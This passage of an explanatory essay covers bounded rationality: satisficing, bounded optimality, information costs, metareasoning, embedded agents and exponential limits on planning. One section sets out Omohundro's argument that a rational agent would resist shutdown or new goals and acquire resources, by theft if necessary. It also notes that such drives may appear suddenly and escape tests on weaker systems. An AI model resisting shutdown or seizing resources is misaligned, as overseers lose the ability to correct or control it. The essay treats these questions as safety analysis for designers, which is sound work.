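The examples show that each simple architecture is good enough in some cases, but not that the best design always follows this order, because much depends on which resource is scarce. Shannon's chess dictionary is a stimulus-response system that lists a move for each of about $10^{43}$ positions, so it would need far more memory than any program that deliberates. But a designer with plenty of memory and very little time per move may do best to replace reasoning with a table.

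### Whether extra computing power helps less and less

Omohundro also describes a graph of the best system's expected utility against its resources. The curve never falls, because a machine can leave spare resources unused, and it levels off once the machine is fully rational. Omohundro expects it to be concave in most cases, so each additional unit of resources adds less than the last. The system uses the first units to capture the broad structure of the environment, and later ones only to refine its behaviour.

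Exact search gives some support for this, because the horizon an agent can search grows only with the logarithm of computing power. If every extra step adds the same utility, utility also grows logarithmically.

The combination lock is an exception. Suppose the code is 314159 and the agent senses nothing useful while setting the dials. An automaton with fewer than six memory states has to return to an earlier state before it finishes, and then it repeats the same cycle, so it can't produce the code. Its utility is 0 with one to five memory states and 1 with six.

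This matters when a designer has to divide resources between agents. Omohundro's rule is to give each agent resources until the slope of its curve equals the marginal cost. The rule can explain why insects survive alongside mammals, because in a simple enough niche a bigger brain isn't worth the extra resources it needs. But suppose a designer has 60 memory states to share among 20 agents, each facing a lock like this one. If each agent gets three states, no locks open. The slope is zero for every agent, so a designer following the rule has no reason to change the allocation, even though giving six states to each of ten agents would open ten locks. The same problem can arise in any task that rewards only a complete and correct answer.

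### Satisficing

Long before Omohundro, economists worried about the time and effort that choosing takes. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, credits Herbert Simon's 1955 work with the term "bounded rationality", meaning the rationality that limited agents can achieve. Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent sets a good-enough level, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that reaches it.

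Suppose each option's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and looking at an option reduces the agent's final payoff by 0.02. On average, an agent that accepts anything above 0.5 looks at two options and ends up with $0.75-0.04=0.71$. With a threshold of 0.8, it looks at five and ends up with $0.9-0.1=0.8$. With a threshold of 0.99, it looks at a hundred and ends up with $0.995-2\approx-1$.

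The best threshold here is exactly 0.8. When the agent has an option worth 0.8, another look has a 20% chance of finding a better one, with an average improvement of 0.1. The expected gain is therefore 0.02, which equals the penalty for looking. Satisficing can therefore be optimal, but finding the right threshold requires knowing about the options and doing some calculation. Simon's agent instead raises its threshold when good options are easy to find and lowers it when they are scarce. This takes little computation but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best threshold.

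### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian maximise expected utility over programs rather than actions. For a given machine and set of environments, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility that the machine can run. That expected utility takes into account whatever happens in the environment while the machine is computing.

Return to the missile battery, where half the rockets have a 10% chance of hitting a building and half have a 2% chance. A rocket lands 45 seconds after launch. Three programs are available:

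- An exact program takes 60 seconds, so its answer always comes too late. The battery never fires and loses 120,000 dollars per rocket on average.
- A program that fires at everything takes one second and loses 112,000.
- A program that first separates the dangerous rockets from the others takes 20 seconds and loses 80,000.

The sorting program is bounded-optimal on this computer, but the best program depends on the hardware. On a computer three times slower, the sorting program would take 60 seconds and also miss every rocket, so the designer should choose the program that fires at everything.

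A bounded-optimal program, unlike a perfectly rational one, is feasible by definition, because the designer picks it from programs the machine can run. Omohundro's automata express slow thinking less directly. An automaton makes one transition per sensation, so a long calculation has to be a series of memory states, each with a default action.

### A charge for information

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, put a price on decision-making instead of fixing a machine. The agent starts with default probabilities $p_0(a)$ for its actions and can change them to $p(a)$, but it pays for the change. It maximises

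$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a)-\alpha\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

where $U(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$. The second sum measures how far the new probabilities are from the default ones, and $\alpha$ is the price. The best choice is to make $p(a)$ proportional to $p_0(a)\,e^{U(a)/\alpha}$.

For example, suppose action R is worth 1.3, action L is worth 1.2, and the default is to choose each with probability 0.5. At $\alpha=0.1$, the agent picks R 73% of the time. At $\alpha=0.01$ it almost always picks R, and at $\alpha=10$ it picks R only slightly more than half the time. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected utility.

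Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three axioms: utilities must be real numbers, add up (apart from a constant) when events combine, and be higher for more probable events. The third axiom treats an agent's behaviour as evidence of its preferences, so whatever the agent is more likely to do counts as more desirable to it.

The charge is easy to calculate with, but it doesn't measure computing time. If the default is to pick one of a million lock codes at random, the charge for moving to the right code is $\alpha\ln 10^6$, or about $13.8\alpha$, whether the code is written on the lock or a program has to try up to a million codes to find it. The charge reflects computing time better if the agent searches by drawing random codes from its default. It then needs about a million draws, and the charge grows with the logarithm of that number. A designer who cares about running time should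 compare programs on the actual machine.

### Deciding how long to decide

Suppose an agent knows that lever L is worth 1.2. It believes that a long calculation would show lever R to be worth either 0.9 or 1.5, with equal probability. If it chooses now, it expects 1.2 from either lever. If it calculates first, it expects $0.5\times1.5+0.5\times1.2=1.35$, so the calculation is worth doing if performing it reduces the agent's utility by less than 0.15.

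But working this out also took a calculation, and the agent could have first asked whether that calculation was worth doing. If the agent must justify every calculation with another, it never starts, which is the regress Savage suspected.

One response is that rational choice doesn't require calculation. Doyle distinguishes explicitly rational choices, which the agent reaches by comparing alternatives, from implicitly rational ones, which happen to be best. A traveller can do well by copying a companion who has similar tastes and knows the place better. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly treats habits and plans as ways to maximise expected utility with little computation. Someone who has decided to go to the shop can keep walking without reconsidering at every step, unless something surprising happens.

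The textbook adds that calculating is usually the wrong choice by the standard of expected utility. An agent that can turn left, turn right, or stop to work out which is better will turn left or right anyway, so calculating first only lowers its expected utility. This is true of an ideal agent, which already knows everything its evidence implies, but not of people. In another of the textbook's examples, somebody offers 100 pounds for the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. An ideal agent would immediately reply "181 and 457" and have no use for a calculator, but most people would gladly pay for one. So the response explains how an agent can choose well without calculating, but it doesn't help a limited agent decide when to calculate.

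Bounded optimality better explains how thinking can get started. A program that thinks for one second and one that thinks for ten each have some expected utility, even if nobody has calculated it. The agent just runs its program and doesn't need to justify each step. The designer still has to decide how long to search for a better program, but may have a year to prepare for decisions the agent has to make in a second. The designer may never know whether the chosen program is the best.

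In practice, one simple rule for how much to compute is often enough. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions AI systems that choose how precisely to calculate and compute more when more is at stake. If the rule takes 1% of the computing time, a second rule for deciding when to use it could save at most that 1%.

A program that doesn't know its deadline can also run its calculation with a time limit of one second, then again with two, four, eight and so on, keeping the latest finished answer. If the deadline comes after the first second, the last finished run had at least a quarter of the total time. Assuming that longer runs give better answers, the program therefore does as well as one that knew the deadline but ran on a computer a quarter as fast.

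### When the computation is part of the world

The probabilities in the formula depend on the agent's actions but not on the computation used to choose them. Two programs that take the same actions therefore get the same score, even if running one drains the agent's battery.

Suppose a delivery robot has 120 units of charge. An unplanned trip uses 10 units and a planned one uses 8, but planning a route uses another 3. If the robot never plans, it makes 12 deliveries. If it plans every trip, it makes 10. If it plans once and reuses the route, it makes 14. A designer who ignores the charge that planning uses sees no difference between planning once and planning every time.

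The obvious repair is to treat thinking as an action and its result as a sensation, which requires a prior that gives probabilities for the results of the agent's own calculations. But the ordinary rules of probability require the agent to be certain of the factors of 82,717 already, so it would see no point in calculating them. To value thinking, the agent needs a prior that leaves it unsure about mathematics, which breaks those rules.

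An agent inside its world is also smaller than the world. An agent with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ memory states. A world that contains the agent and one independent light switch can have twice as many states, so the agent can't have a different memory state for each state of the world.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model this situation formally in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their worlds resemble Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can run any computer program, so an agent can be a pattern of cells within it. They prove that the agent then faces a partially observable problem with infinitely many world states, which is more than an agent of any size can represent.

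They also propose a goal for such agents, interactivity, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past. An agent that pursues this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their tests, deep nonlinear neural networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks reached higher levels as their capacity grew. But the need to keep learning depends on the goal. An agent whose only task is to move left has nothing more to learn, however big its world is.

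The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues address a different part of the problem, because they can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. Agents might be similar because they share an origin, as with several AI systems built from the same base model. But the universal version of these agents still doesn't account for the computation that thinking requires.

### Whether the ideal agent's drives carry over

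Omohundro uses the formula mainly to make an argument about safety. A rational robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good opponents would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could win no more games once unplugged. It would also resist being given a second goal, such as playing checkers, because that would leave less time for chess. It would try to get more computers and money, by theft if necessary, because they would help it play better. Almost any other goal would give an agent similar reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives.

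Omohundro thinks the drives apply to limited agents almost as strongly as to fully rational ones, and points out that insects avoid predators expertly even though their responses are preprogrammed. Weaker systems may be unable to act fully on their motivations at first, but Omohundro expects them to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. Designers should therefore avoid harmful motivations even in systems too weak to act on them.

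The insects support a narrower conclusion, that a rationally shaped system protects itself only against threats that were likely or serious enough in the shaper's prior to justify a response. Evolution shaped insects among predators, so a fleeing response was worth the brain cells it used. The agent that always moves left will not resist somebody who picks it up. It also has no drive to improve itself, because neither of its rules concerns improvement.

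Limited look-ahead can remove a drive even from an agent that plans. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step, but could spend three steps earning nothing while it gets a second computer, and then earn 2 points per step. Over $h$ steps, the second computer gives it $2(h-3)$ points instead of $h$, which is better only if $h$ is greater than 6. A small increase in computing power that lets the robot look seven steps ahead instead of six could therefore make the drive appear suddenly, and tests on the weaker robot would not reveal it beforehand.

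On the other hand, the robot doesn't have to look ahead if its designer has already done so. Suppose a designer tries thousands of variants over long runs and keeps those with the highest totals. The winners may well include a robot that takes any computer it finds out of simple habit, and so acquires resources without working out why they are useful. This is a better reason than the insects to expect the drives in limited systems. The training conditions matter, because short runs or a penalty for taking computers would favour different habits.

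An agent should also stop seeking computing power once more of it would make no difference. The agent with three pulls gains nothing from a third memory state. But the result of Lewandowski and colleagues suggests that an agent with an open-ended goal may always have use for more capacity, since it is always smaller than its world.

A sound conclusion about an ideal agent can depend on an assumption that no real agent satisfies. For instance, whether an ideal agent cooperates with its exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma can depend on whether it counts itself as part of the world. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't directly provide a design for a modern engine. Similarly, Omohundro's argument gives designers good reason to check capable, long-range planners for these drives, but it can't show that a particular limited program has them.

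### Whether exponential cost limits AI

Because exact planning takes exponential time, AI might seem likely to reach a ceiling soon, even as computing power grows. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. Even if all of that growth went into exact search, an agent with ten sensations and ten actions would gain only one extra step of look-ahead every two years.

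The recent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes this very little. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) point out in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the new methods for 3-SAT are only slightly faster than exponential. With $n$ variables, the exponent of the running time is now of order $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ instead of $n$. They propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It implies that no method can solve every 3-SAT formula in $2^{n^c}$ steps for any fixed $c < 1$.

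Brunner and colleagues show that most of the older lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with a very small loss in the exponent. Their method also applies to Omohundro's agent. If the agent sets every variable of a formula itself, acting rationally means making the formula true whenever possible, and the horizon is only slightly longer than the number of variables. So if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm can compute the rational action for every such problem in $2^{N^{0.99}}$ steps, even with an extra factor polynomial in the length of the description.

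The new methods also remain useless in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

These limits apply to advanced AI, but only to exact answers in the hardest cases. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation than the worst case requires. They also say that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from better search, using learned estimates of how good a position is and models that leave out irrelevant detail.

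Mathematics provides strong evidence for this view. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so no machine could find a long proof by trying them all. Yet AI models found the methods that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Aaronson reports that on 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP and VNP differ, which is an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P and NP differ. The result implies that nothing, including an AI, can use an arithmetic circuit of polynomial size to compute the permanent, a quantity defined from a matrix's entries.

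The limits matter more when an opponent can choose the problem. Cipher designers look for problems that are hard in almost every case. With a good cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, but adds very little work for the user. A more capable AI can't overcome this by thinking for longer, although it may find a flaw in the cipher or steal the key. Basu and Sabin warn that a solution to P versus NP could endanger everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets. That danger would arise only if the solution were a fast algorithm for NP problems, rather than a proof that none exists.

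Exponential computation time also limits people, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stop near human ability. A chess program that searches slightly further ahead than its opponent will usually win, even if both are far from perfect play. Limits other than search may be more immediate, such as the time an experiment on a living organism takes however fast the AI computes. Genewein and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligent AI could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.
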